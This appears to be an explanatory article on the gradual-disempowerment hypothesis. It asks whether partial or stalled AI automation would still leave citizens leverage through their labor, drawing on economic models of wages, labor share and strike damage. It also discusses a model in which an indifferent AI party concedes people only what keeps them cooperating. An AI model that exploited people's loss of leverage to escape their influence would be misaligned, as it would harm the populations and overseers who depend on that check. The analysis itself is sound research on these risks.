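# Whether partial automation erodes the leverage citizens' labor gives them

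## The claim that governments and firms will stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly and permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the roles they now fill. This could happen without any machine seeking power, whereas older accounts of AI risk mostly describe a sudden takeover by machines that do. The hypothesis rests on the claim that firms and governments serve ordinary people because they need their work, taxes and obedience, and so have to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI ends that need, firms and governments will no longer have this reason to serve people.

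People who make this argument usually imagine AI improving until it can do nearly everything a person can. But AI could also stall after taking over much of the work, with people still needed for the rest. It is far from obvious that people would lose their leverage over firms and governments in that case, and a few irreplaceable workers might even gain leverage.

### The argument and its six claims

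Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the hypothesis its name. They use the word "alignment" broadly, for the degree to which any system, whether a computer program or a government, satisfies what people want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and economies broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
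2. Two things keep them that way. People act on them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labor and cognition, which ties them to human interests implicitly.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both ties weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
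5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. Companies can turn economic power into political influence, for example.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems together, people will probably become disempowered: unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is easy to see because somebody sets out to change something, while implicit control requires no such intention. For example, a government that wants tax revenue and capable soldiers has a reason to run schools even if nobody votes for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They point out that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and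 those people can refuse orders. Past regimes committed atrocities while relying on their populations, but that reliance left people some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A government that didn't rely on its population would not face these limits on its power.

Strikes are hard to place in this scheme. Kulveit and colleagues list them with boycotts and ethical shopping as explicit tools, but a strike has force only if the employer relies on the strikers. They recognize this, since they expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses their argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says ordinary people have influence because of what they could do if ignored, including not being around to do the work. He thinks this matters more than the link between paying taxes and having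 representation.

### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. They argue that states and corporations look after ordinary people because people generate taxes or profits, and because people can affect whether the powerful keep their power, through votes or credible threats. So a state builds schools and courts because productive citizens repay the cost many times over, and a technology company short of engineers offers them free meals and does their laundry. When AI brings in the money instead, those investments no longer pay off. The name refers to the "resource curse" of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and often neglect their people.

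A common reply is that some jobs will always go to humans because customers insist on it. Parents, for instance, want a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers doesn't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools. This is a good answer, but it works only if the pupils will have no productive future, because an economy that still needs educated adults gives somebody a reason to fund schools.

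In the first version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago explicitly assumed artificial general intelligence, meaning a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The curse would begin once such systems were widely available and also cheaper and more reliable than people, and the outcome would be fixed one to five years later. In the later series, Drago and Laine assume more complete automation. They warn in the introduction of projects that "would comprehensively automate all work", and predict in the central essay that AI and robots will replace the need for people in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy "entirely". Their explanation of why the intelligence curse should be worse than the oil version depends on this complete replacement, since an oil state still needs people to run things. They add that AI, unlike oil, will keep improving.

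Both points fail if AI stops improving early. The Intelligence Curse describes what the world might look like then, but only as a temporary stage in which agents do the work that can be done on a computer and people earn wages from manual labor until robots catch up. If robots never catch up, that stage would be permanent. Drago and Laine also don't claim that incentives make the outcome inevitable. Their chapter on the social contract acknowledges that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, though it argues that incentives shape societies in the long run.

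### How complete the replacement has to be

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence through "incremental" progress in AI, without any single transformative advance. "Incremental" refers only to the pace of change, however, and the strongest steps in their argument involve nearly full replacement of people. Machines become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions" and perform "virtually any cognitive task" more efficiently. The paper sketches two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have very little influence, and even there labor's share of national income tends toward zero. In the harsher one, people cannot secure necessities.

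Both critics and supporters have read the argument this way. Mowshowitz takes it to be about a world where AI leads in essentially all domains by a widening margin. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is mostly skeptical, also starts from a world in which human labor has lost its value. Neither considers the case where human labor keeps some of its value.

The third claim, however, can reasonably be read as a matter of degree, with alignment weakening as reliance falls, even if reliance never reaches zero. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified simulation, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. But the simulated economy is moving toward full automation, so the simulation does not show what would happen to wages if automation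 stopped partway. Workers may already be losing some leverage. In October 2026, the chief economist of the European Central Bank said that AI was limiting workers' power to bargain over wages, according to iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power* (2026).

The best formal support for this reading comes from Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In this model people and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, runs from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing without them. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most a share 1 − θ, because that is the fraction of its output it would lose if they stopped cooperating. People, for their part, need some share x to be as well off as they were before AI. When people have no other way to hurt the AI, and when keeping them at work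 takes no more than x, a bargain that leaves them that well off is possible only if

x < 1 − θ.

If people need 30 percent of the resources, they lose their leverage once the AI is 70 percent independent, even though 30 percent of its output still depends on them. So people can lose their leverage well before they stop being needed.

The limit on independence (θ) below which a good bargain remains possible depends on how productive AI makes everyone. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources in human hands s times as productive, people need only a 1/s share to match their old standard of living. If s is 2, they need half, and the limit is 50 percent. If s is 10, they need a tenth, and the limit is 90 percent. The AI's raw capability is not part of the condition, so if progress stalls while θ is below the limit, a good bargain remains possible for as long as θ stays there.

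Mohseni also shows that if the AI side holds nearly all the bargaining power, people get only what keeps them working or what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is larger. This holds even when the AI depends on them completely. If several identical groups can supply the same work, each can undercut the others, and none gets more than it would have without a deal. The model is limited in two ways as a guide to citizens and their governments. It measures how well off people are, and a population can be comfortable without having any say. It also treats AI as the other party in the bargain, although Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, that party is whoever controls the AI.

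The case for partial loss seems broadly sound about the direction of the effect, since less reliance on people's labor means less leverage for them, other things being equal. But the sixth claim is that people end up unable to influence outcomes. Supporting it requires knowing how much leverage people would have to lose for that to happen, and whether they would lose that much if AI progress stalled. Other things may also not be equal, because automating some tasks can make an economy depend more heavily on the people who do the others.

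### Partial automation and a plateau in AI

Partial automation means that machines do some of the tasks in a job or an economy and people must still do the rest. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2026) gives the example of radiology, where a system can automate one part of the work but the radiologist's full range of duties "defies automation at present". A hospital that owns such a system depends less on radiologists for that part but still cannot run its radiology department without them.

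Plateaued AI is AI whose capabilities have stopped improving before it can do all human work. Adoption can continue after the plateau, because firms and ministries take years to reorganize around a new tool, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would keep pushing them to use whatever existing systems can do. Their reliance on people would therefore keep falling for some time after the last improvement, until they needed people only for the tasks that machines cannot do. How much they would still need people at that point is an open question.

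In the reverse case, where adoption halts while capability grows, workers would have less leverage than they might seem to. They would keep their jobs, but an employer could answer any demand by threatening to install machines that already exist. Under a true plateau in capability, the employer could not make that threat about the remaining tasks. Employers may take some time to believe that the plateau is real, though, and a firm that expects the next model to do the work could refuse a strike demand it would otherwise have met.

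AI was still advancing fast in late 2026, with no sign of a general stall. The plateau is a hypothetical that helps show how much of the disempowerment argument depends on complete replacement. It also isolates the assumption of uninterrupted technical progress, which critics have noticed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios take this progress for granted and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out resistance that might slow or redirect AI, so society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes and revolts and give reasons to expect them to fail. But their main reasons, AI substitutes for workers and an AI-enhanced security apparatus, also depend on how much AI can do.

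### Labor leverage and when a threat succeeds

Labor leverage is the power people have over firms and governments because they can withhold work that those institutions need. It overlaps with several other kinds of power that can grow or shrink independently of it.

Labor leverage is most easily confused with wages. A wage roughly reflects what one more worker adds, whereas leverage depends on what happens when most of the workers stop together. A fashionable portrait painter may earn more than the whole night shift at a waterworks, but a city can do without portraits more easily than without water. Leverage also differs from votes, which have force only while those in office respect the count. Withheld work can hurt even a government that holds no elections. Theorists of democratization dispute whether voting rights themselves rest on labor leverage. Purchasing power can also exist without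 labor leverage, as it does for a retired shareholder. Davidson points out that income from capital would continue after wages had gone. Only a small fraction of people would own that capital, so Davidson expects most people to lose economic power while a few keep it.

A simple inequality describes when a threat to withhold work should succeed:

p × D > C

Here p is the chance that enough people join and hold out, D is the damage their withdrawal would do to the firm or government, and C is what it would lose by granting the concession they demand. The left side is the loss the firm or government can expect if it refuses. When that loss exceeds C, it can expect to lose less by giving in.

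In practice, the p that counts is the target's own estimate. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats have a built-in implausibility because carrying them out harms the person who makes them. Ellsberg's remedies include binding oneself irrevocably and staking something one will lose by backing down. A union leader uses the second remedy by publicly promising to resign unless the members walk out.

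People must also be able to withstand the consequences of withholding their labor. Strikers lose pay, and in many countries they risk dismissal or prison. If their savings last two weeks, they cannot inflict the damage of a two-month stoppage, however much the country needs them. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, the share people can bargain for stays the same or falls as conflict does them more harm.

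Partial automation can weaken or strengthen workers' leverage, as an invented case shows. A government's 5,000 railway signallers threaten a month-long strike unless they get a pay settlement worth $150 million. The government expects the strike to cost it $600 million if it holds, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will. The expected loss is $300 million, so the government should settle. If new machines could run two-thirds of the trains without signallers, the damage would fall to $200 million and the expected loss to $100 million. The government should then refuse unless it came to think the strike was more than 75 percent likely to hold. If the machines instead let the network carry 50 percent more trains, but a signaller still had to clear every route, a strike would do $900 million of damage and the signallers would have more leverage than before. In either case, signallers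 earning $5,000 a month would together lose $25 million in pay by striking for the month.

The result also depends on what the strikers demand, so the same workers can win a raise but fail to protect an election. Suppose the signallers want the government to abandon a plan to postpone elections indefinitely, and the government values that plan at $2 billion. Even a strike that is certain to hold, on the busier network, would do less than half the damage needed to make the government give in.

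To block disempowerment, then, labor leverage has to do more than win good settlements. People must still be able to organize and afford some withdrawal of work for which p × D exceeds C, when C is what a government or firm would lose by leaving people their influence, meaning free elections, the right to organize, and a real share of income. This must remain true after adoption has run its course. The leverage must also serve the population at large, since a small group that nobody can replace might use its position only for itself.

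Gradual change makes this leverage harder to use in one respect. A government that removes people's influence in small steps gains little from each step, so C is low each time and a modest threat would be enough to reverse it. But each step also does people little harm, so few of them will give up a month's pay over it, and a population with enough leverage to stop every step could still never strike.

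## What human work is worth when machines do part of the job

How much people can gain by withholding work depends on how badly firms and governments need the work that machines leave to humans. What employers would pay for that work is a first indication of this need. Many of economists' findings about this pay favor workers. Machines that take over most of the tasks in an economy can raise the pay of the people who do the rest, and sometimes even the share of income that goes to people. But the share rises only if the economy cannot grow without the remaining human work, and AI could stall at a point where growth no longer depends on that work.

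### Tasks, machines and the labor share

Economists usually model automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether a person or a machine does each one. *Tasks at Work* (2026) gives the example of assembly, which could be done by craft workers, less skilled workers, people with computerized equipment, or robots. Automation moves a task from people to machines, but technology can also create new tasks, some of which only people can do at first.

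The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. In the United States it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, as Autor and Kausik report in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Whether extra machines raise or lower the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace people. If firms use s percent more machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, the elasticity is s. People and machines mainly complement each other when the elasticity is below 1, like drivers and trucks, and mainly replace each other when it is above 1, like cashiers and self-checkout machines.

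A standard formula for output combines these ideas:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of human work and s is the elasticity. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on machines, not a count of the tasks they do. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a version in which this weight is the machines' share of tasks raised to the power 1/s, so it changes with s even if the division of tasks stays the same. If employers pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, the labor share is (1 − a)L^r divided by the sum in square brackets.

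Suppose that a is 0.8 and that K and L both start at 1. Output is then 1, and people earn 20 percent of it. Now let the number of machines quadruple while the number of workers stays the same. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, and the machines' term in the brackets shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. That equals the workers' term, so the labor share rises to 50 percent. If s is 2, then r is 0.5, the machines' term grows to 1.6, and the labor share falls to about 11 percent. Total pay rises in both cases, and it keeps rising if machines multiply much further:

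| Machines (K) | Elasticity (s) | Output | Labor share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 or 2 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.24 | 11% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 99.6% | 4.96 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 650 | 0.8% | 5.10 |

When s is 0.5, the fixed amount of human work keeps output from ever exceeding 5, however many machines there are, but when s is 2, output can grow without limit as machines are added.

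Autor and Kausik estimate s at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialized countries combined, though the second estimate's margin of error is wide enough to include values above 1. Most earlier estimates fall between 0.5 and 1.5. The evidence therefore slightly favors the view that people and machines complement each other, but it comes from decades when most machines could not do cognitive work, and AI may be different.

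If s is below 1, more machines alone would have raised the American labor share, so the fall must have had other causes. Candidates include weaker unions, foreign competition, and machines taking over more tasks, which raises a. Pay can rise even as labor's share falls. Autor and Kausik estimate that the fall accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019, because the accompanying rise in output more than offset labor's smaller share. This holds only if technology or investment caused the fall. If firms gained market power instead, the fall left workers worse off.

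The formula is useful for analyzing plateaued AI because it separates two changes that usually happen together: machines taking over more tasks, which raises a, and machines becoming more plentiful or more efficient at the tasks they already do, which raises K. After AI plateaus and adoption is complete, a stops rising, but firms can keep adding machines for as long as it is profitable. The table therefore roughly describes an economy after the plateau, where the labor share could move to almost any level depending on s.

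### Why the rest of a job can gain value

Something similar can happen inside a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so poor work on one task spoils the result of all the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, and does a task better with more time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend the freed time on the tasks that remain.

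In an invented job with four tasks, a worker spends two hours of an eight-hour day on each and achieves a quality of 2 on each, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 1.5. The worker now has four hours for each of the other two and achieves a quality of 4 on each. Output more than doubles, to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36, even though the machine does its two tasks worse than the worker did.

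*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that explains the model, gives output before and after automation in general terms. It follows that if machines take over k of a job's n tasks, output rises whenever their quality, as a fraction of what the worker used to achieve, exceeds

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

If machines took over five of a job's ten tasks, they would raise output as long as they were more than half as good at those tasks as the worker was.

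The benefit runs out if automation goes too far. In the four-task job, giving the machine a third task lowers output from 36 to 27, and giving it the fourth lowers output to about 5. A machine with a quality of 3 is better than the worker originally was at any of the tasks, but it still produces only 81 alone, compared with 216 alongside a worker who does one task. To replace the worker without lowering output, it would have to do the last task as well as a person who spends the whole day on it. Automating that task would save the firm a salary, however, so it might accept the lower output.

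Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labor income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also argue that when tasks depend on one another in this way, the popular indices of "exposure" to AI, which roughly add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many people will lose their work.

This seems right for a surgeon or an architect, but less so for a long-haul truck driver, whose job consists mostly of driving. Even where the model fits, higher output per worker can mean fewer workers. In the essay's example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. It keeps or expands its workforce only if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

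The value of the remaining human work also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes work on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do may earn more. If it takes over the most expert part of a job instead, more people can do the rest and wages may fall. Workers who are hard to replace are better placed to make demands, so automating the easy parts of a job should generally leave the people who do it with more leverage than automating the hard parts.

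### When an essential task stays human

The elasticity of substitution can change as automation spreads. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models work as two sub-tasks, neither of which can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a job might consist of drafting, which machines can do, and checking, which only people can do. While machines are scarce, people do both, and each additional machine replaces some of the people who draft, so the labor share falls. Once machines do all the drafting and everyone has moved to checking, people and machines no longer compete. The elasticity then drops below 1, and the labor share rises toward 100 percent as more machines are added. Output and wages approach a ceiling, which can rise only if there are more people or if people check faster.

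The outcome reverses if machines also learn to check. People may specialize in checking for a while and see their share of income rise. But once machines are plentiful enough to do both sub-tasks, output grows without limit and the labor share falls toward zero. In the simplest version of the model, the wage then stops changing.

The labor share falls at first in both cases, so a decline in the early years of automation does not show which outcome will follow. Growiec illustrates the difference with Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak while automating gradually, and Instagram, which began in 2010 with a team of fifteen and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Instagram needed phones and mobile networks that a great many people built and ran.

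A labor share near 100 percent is also an artifact of leaving buildings, equipment and computer hardware out of the model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes them. In its framework, people keep a lasting share of income, the owners of physical capital get the rest, and the share going to AI software shrinks toward zero. This long-run result holds whether AI remains a tool in people's hands or does some essential tasks entirely by itself while others still require people. The gains to the owners of AI may last longer in the second case, but they still fade. The human share vanishes only if AI can do every essential task.

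Partial automation might last even if AI progress doesn't plateau, because full automation can cost too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, start from the fact that AI systems improve predictably but with diminishing returns as developers add data and computing power. Good accuracy may be cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A cost-minimizing firm will stop improving its system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labor it would save, and will pay people to handle the cases the system leaves uncertain.

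Li and colleagues apply this to computer vision, using 420 tasks from 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about how accurate each task has to be. For firms that build their own systems, automation would be worthwhile only for work that makes up about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks. Most of the savings would come from automating tasks partly rather than fully. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

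Their own results make this less reassuring for workers. When many firms share one system, each pays a small part of the development cost, so better systems become worth building. Firms that adopt them typically automate most of the task and leave people a small part of it. The 11 percent figure also covers only vision, and Li and colleagues expect the total to be considerably larger once language models are included.

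Work that machines do too expensively differs from work they cannot do, because a plateau in what AI can do would not stop its cost from falling. A radiographer whose job survives only because a sufficiently accurate system costs too much could still lose it ten years after the last real advance in AI. The decline could be slow, though. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), even an economy heading for full automation takes a long time to automate the last tasks.

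### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that labor's share of income tends to zero. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of work.

- Bottleneck work is work without which output cannot keep growing. If output grows without limit, then either the amount of this work grows without limit too, or its price does. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science, and policing.
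- Supplementary work is work that people value but that the economy can grow without expanding. Output can grow without limit while both the amount and the price of this work stay bounded. The examples include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Suppose both assumptions hold and people alone still do some bottleneck work. As computing power grows, the economy produces more and more of everything else, while the amount of this work stays fixed. The work therefore becomes more and more valuable, until it pays to use computers for it. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work beside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

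From that point on, human work adds to what computers produce instead of multiplying it. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power is never free. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. But because output grows without limit while wages stay bounded, the share of income that goes to people approaches zero.

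By Restrepo's own figures, that limit is far away. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. The share becomes negligible only if computing power grows far beyond its present level. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that it will in *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo. They note that the yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018.

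If AI plateaus, the assumption that it will be able to do every kind of work no longer holds. Computing power may still keep growing, since firms could go on building data centers to run the systems they already have. The effect on workers then depends on which kinds of work AI still cannot do.

If some of the work left to people is bottleneck work, Restrepo's definition implies that output cannot grow without limit unless that work expands or its price rises without limit. The number of people who can do it is limited, so either growth stops, as in Growiec's model, or their pay keeps rising. Restrepo treats this position as temporary. Workers whose tasks firms want to automate but cannot will earn a premium for their scarcity, then lose it once the last of those tasks can be automated. After a plateau, some of those tasks would never become automatable, so workers would not lose the premium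 this way.

If only supplementary work is left, the plateau does very little for the labor share. Output can keep growing while pay stays bounded, so the share can still tend to zero, even though people do work that no machine can do. Thompson and colleagues argue that Restrepo does not need to assume that AI can do everything, because most of the results hold if it can do enough tasks for output to grow without bound. Their example of work that computers might never replace is professional sport, where people pay to watch other people struggle, and a shortage of athletes would not stop an economy from growing.

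Restrepo's definitions also test one type of work at a time, which could mislead. Either of two kinds of human work might be dispensable as long as the other can expand, even if the two are not dispensable together. If only people can do both kinds, the pair is a bottleneck, though neither is one separately. The condition proposed by Thompson and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests whether the automated tasks are enough by themselves.

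Citizens' leverage depends more on which jobs AI can't do than on how many it can. The Intelligence Curse treats the stage in which robots are bad at manual work as temporary. If it were permanent, people would still repair power lines, harvest crops and deliver goods, and most of that is probably bottleneck work. If AI instead learned to do everything except jobs where customers insist on a human, people would be left with work like waiting tables and performing live. They might enjoy it and earn a decent living, but growth would not depend on them.

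The distinction also concerns only growth. Restrepo classes judges as supplementary workers, which may be reasonable for an economist. But a government that wants to imprison its opponents might badly need cooperative judges, regardless of how much they contribute to output.

### How much human work has to be left

Even work that is essential to production may not keep wages up if there is too little of it. Korinek and Suh show this with a model in which tasks differ in complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

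In one version of the model, human tasks have a maximum complexity because human brains are finite. The frontier eventually passes this maximum, automation is complete, and wages collapse. In the other version there is no maximum, so some tasks always remain for people. Wages can rise forever, but only if enough of the tasks are very complex. If too few are, wages eventually collapse even though automation is never complete.

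Wages can collapse before automation is complete because people run out of work that only they can do. If a unit of machines can do as much of a task as a unit of labor, and machines can do 90 percent of the tasks, human work is scarce only while there are more than nine units of machines for each unit of labor. With fewer machines, some people end up doing tasks that machines could do equally well, and everybody's wage falls to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

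Wages can fall steeply as automation advances. In an example from Korinek and Suh, there are ten units of machines for each unit of labor and an elasticity of 0.2, so tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent.

If automation reached a plateau, machines would stop taking over new tasks but keep accumulating in the tasks they already do, whichever version of the model is right. That should eventually help workers. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of harder tasks remains for people. Once enough machines have accumulated, human work becomes scarce again and wages rise with output. The recovery could take years, and people who had lost most of their income in the meantime would find it hard to strike.

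How high wages could go depends heavily on the last few tasks. Under Korinek and Suh's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of machines, the wage is 100 times its level before automation if machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and 10,000 times if they can do 99 percent. At 100 percent, it falls back to its original level. No real economy would reach wages that high, since investors would stop buying machines long before an additional one earned nothing. But labor can keep its value without such large increases. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise concludes that labor income can hold up while the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero, provided that workers become productive enough or capital grows fast enough.

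But people might not be the scarcest thing in the economy. Korinek and Suh find that if minerals or some other fixed resource hold back growth, the economy can stagnate and wages collapse at the same time. In an economy short of both copper and electricians, the owners of copper mines may earn a lot while electricians earn little.

Societies could also keep human labor scarce by reserving some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. This might be good policy, but labor leverage cannot rest on it, because a law that reserves jobs for people lasts only while people have enough influence to keep it.

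### Why a high wage is not yet leverage

None of these models includes strikes. Most assume competitive markets, so they can show that human work stays valuable after a plateau, but not what workers could gain by collectively withholding it.

In the last two rows of the table above, where there are 1,000 units of machines, workers earn about 5 in total whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. When it is 0.5, they receive almost all the income, and nothing would be produced without them. When it is 2, they receive less than 1 percent of the income, and output would barely fall if they stopped working. Workers could not tell from their pay alone which of these economies they were in.

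The labor share distinguishes these two cases, but like the wage, it can understate how much the economy depends on workers. In Korinek and Suh's example, labor receives about 9 percent of income when wages have dropped by 85 percent. But the last 9 percent of tasks still require people, and in that model output is zero if nobody does them. Workers' pay is low because there are more of them than those tasks require, so an employer who loses one can easily find another. They would be in a much stronger position if they could all act together.

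Workers' bargaining position can also weaken while their pay is high. Gans warns that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may become more valuable "even as the firm's outside option improves". Until employers accept that AI has stalled, they may refuse the demands of workers whose pay is still rising. The high salaries give employers another reason to look for replacements.

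High pay may also reach very few people. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, they find that automation can produce a shrinking group of superstars whose wages keep growing, while most workers' labor loses much of its value. The one remaining worker at the calculator factory may earn far more than before and be very hard to replace, but the nine who lost their jobs have no work there to withhold.

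## How much a withdrawal of labor can still stop

Employers base pay on what one more worker would add, but a strike removes many workers at once. The production formula used earlier for wages also gives the withdrawal damage, which is the output lost when a given part of the workforce stops working.

Suppose the quantities of machines and human work both start at 1, so output is 1 and the labor share is 1 − a. Some of the workers then stop, and the machines keep running. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so that people and machines mainly complement each other, the formula becomes

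Y = 1 / [a + (1 − a)/L]

With a labor share of 60 percent, close to the American figure for 2019, a stoppage by half the workforce cuts output to 1/(0.4 + 1.2) = 0.625, a loss of 37.5 percent. If automation has reduced the labor share to 20 percent, the same stoppage cuts output only to 1/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.833, a loss of 16.7 percent. But if everybody stops, output falls to zero in both economies.

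If the elasticity is 2, so that machines mainly replace people, the formula becomes Y = [a + (1 − a)√L]², and some output survives even a total stoppage. The table gives the share of output lost in each case:

| Workers who stop | Elasticity 0.5, labor share 60% | Elasticity 0.5, labor share 20% | Elasticity 2, labor share 60% | Elasticity 2, labor share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
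| 50% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 32% | 11% |
| 90% | 84% | 64% | 65% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 36% |

A strike by a tenth of the workforce costs the economy roughly what the strikers earn, however easily machines can replace labor. Whether the economy could do without workers affects the cost only when a large part of the workforce stops working.

Where people remain essential, automation weakens small strikes long before total ones. In the economy with a 60 percent labor share and an elasticity of 0.5, a strike by half the workforce cuts output by 37.5 percent. After automation has reduced the labor share to 20 percent, three-quarters of the workforce would have to strike to do the same damage. If machines can replace people, automation weakens strikes of every size.

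Strikers in the more automated economy have the one advantage of losing less pay relative to the damage they do. At an elasticity of 0.5, a total stoppage destroys $1.67 of output for each dollar of lost wages when the labor share is 60 percent, and $5 when it is 20 percent.

Small strikes could also regain some of their force after AI plateaus. In this formula, the percentage of output lost depends only on the elasticity, the labor share and the fraction of workers who stop. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the number of machines raised the labor share from 20 to 50 percent. A stoppage by half the workforce would then cut output by 33 percent, twice as much as before the new machines. With an elasticity of 2, the same investment would reduce the loss from 11 percent to about 6 percent.

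### Which workers stop

The formula assumes that all workers are interchangeable, so a stoppage by half of them can never reduce output by more than half. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, "the economy would collapse." That could easily be true, but only because some workers are much harder to do without than others. If the half that stopped included everyone who runs the power stations, most of the other half would soon be unable to work.

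A trade's pay is a poor guide to how much damage its workers would do by stopping work. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, start from Charles Hulten's theorem that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of national income. For a small change in the productivity of one group's labor, the relevant share is that group's wages. This approximation can be badly wrong when the change is large. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of American national income, but losing most of the electricity would do far more harm than losing most of Walmart.

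Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cost 0.61 percent of world output when they allow for oil becoming more valuable as it became scarce, compared with 0.23 percent under the simple approximation. They also cite studies finding that over short periods firms have very little ability, and sometimes almost none, to substitute one material for another or to substitute between materials and labor. Most strikes are short, so these estimates are probably a better guide to strike damage than long-run ones.

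The damage a strike does also depends on how much of the industry it covers. Baqaee and Farhi note that different industries mostly complement each other, while firms in the same industry mostly compete. If drivers at one trucking company strike, its customers can call another company, but if all truck drivers strike, shops run out of food. A union that can stop only one firm may therefore do little damage to the country, even if the industry is indispensable.

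### Why a small group can press hard

A group of workers can sometimes raise its pay a great deal because it is small. Alfred Marshall explained this in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with an imagined strike by plasterers. During the strike, builders finish fewer houses, and each one sells for somewhat more. The builders pay no more than before for bricks, timber and other workers. The most they could offer for the plastering is the price of a house minus these other costs, and that may be much more than plasterers usually get.

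Marshall gave four conditions under which the price of something used in production could rise steeply. Applied to a group of workers, they are:

1. Employers have no good substitute for the group's work at a moderate price.
2. Customers will pay much more for the product rather than go without it.
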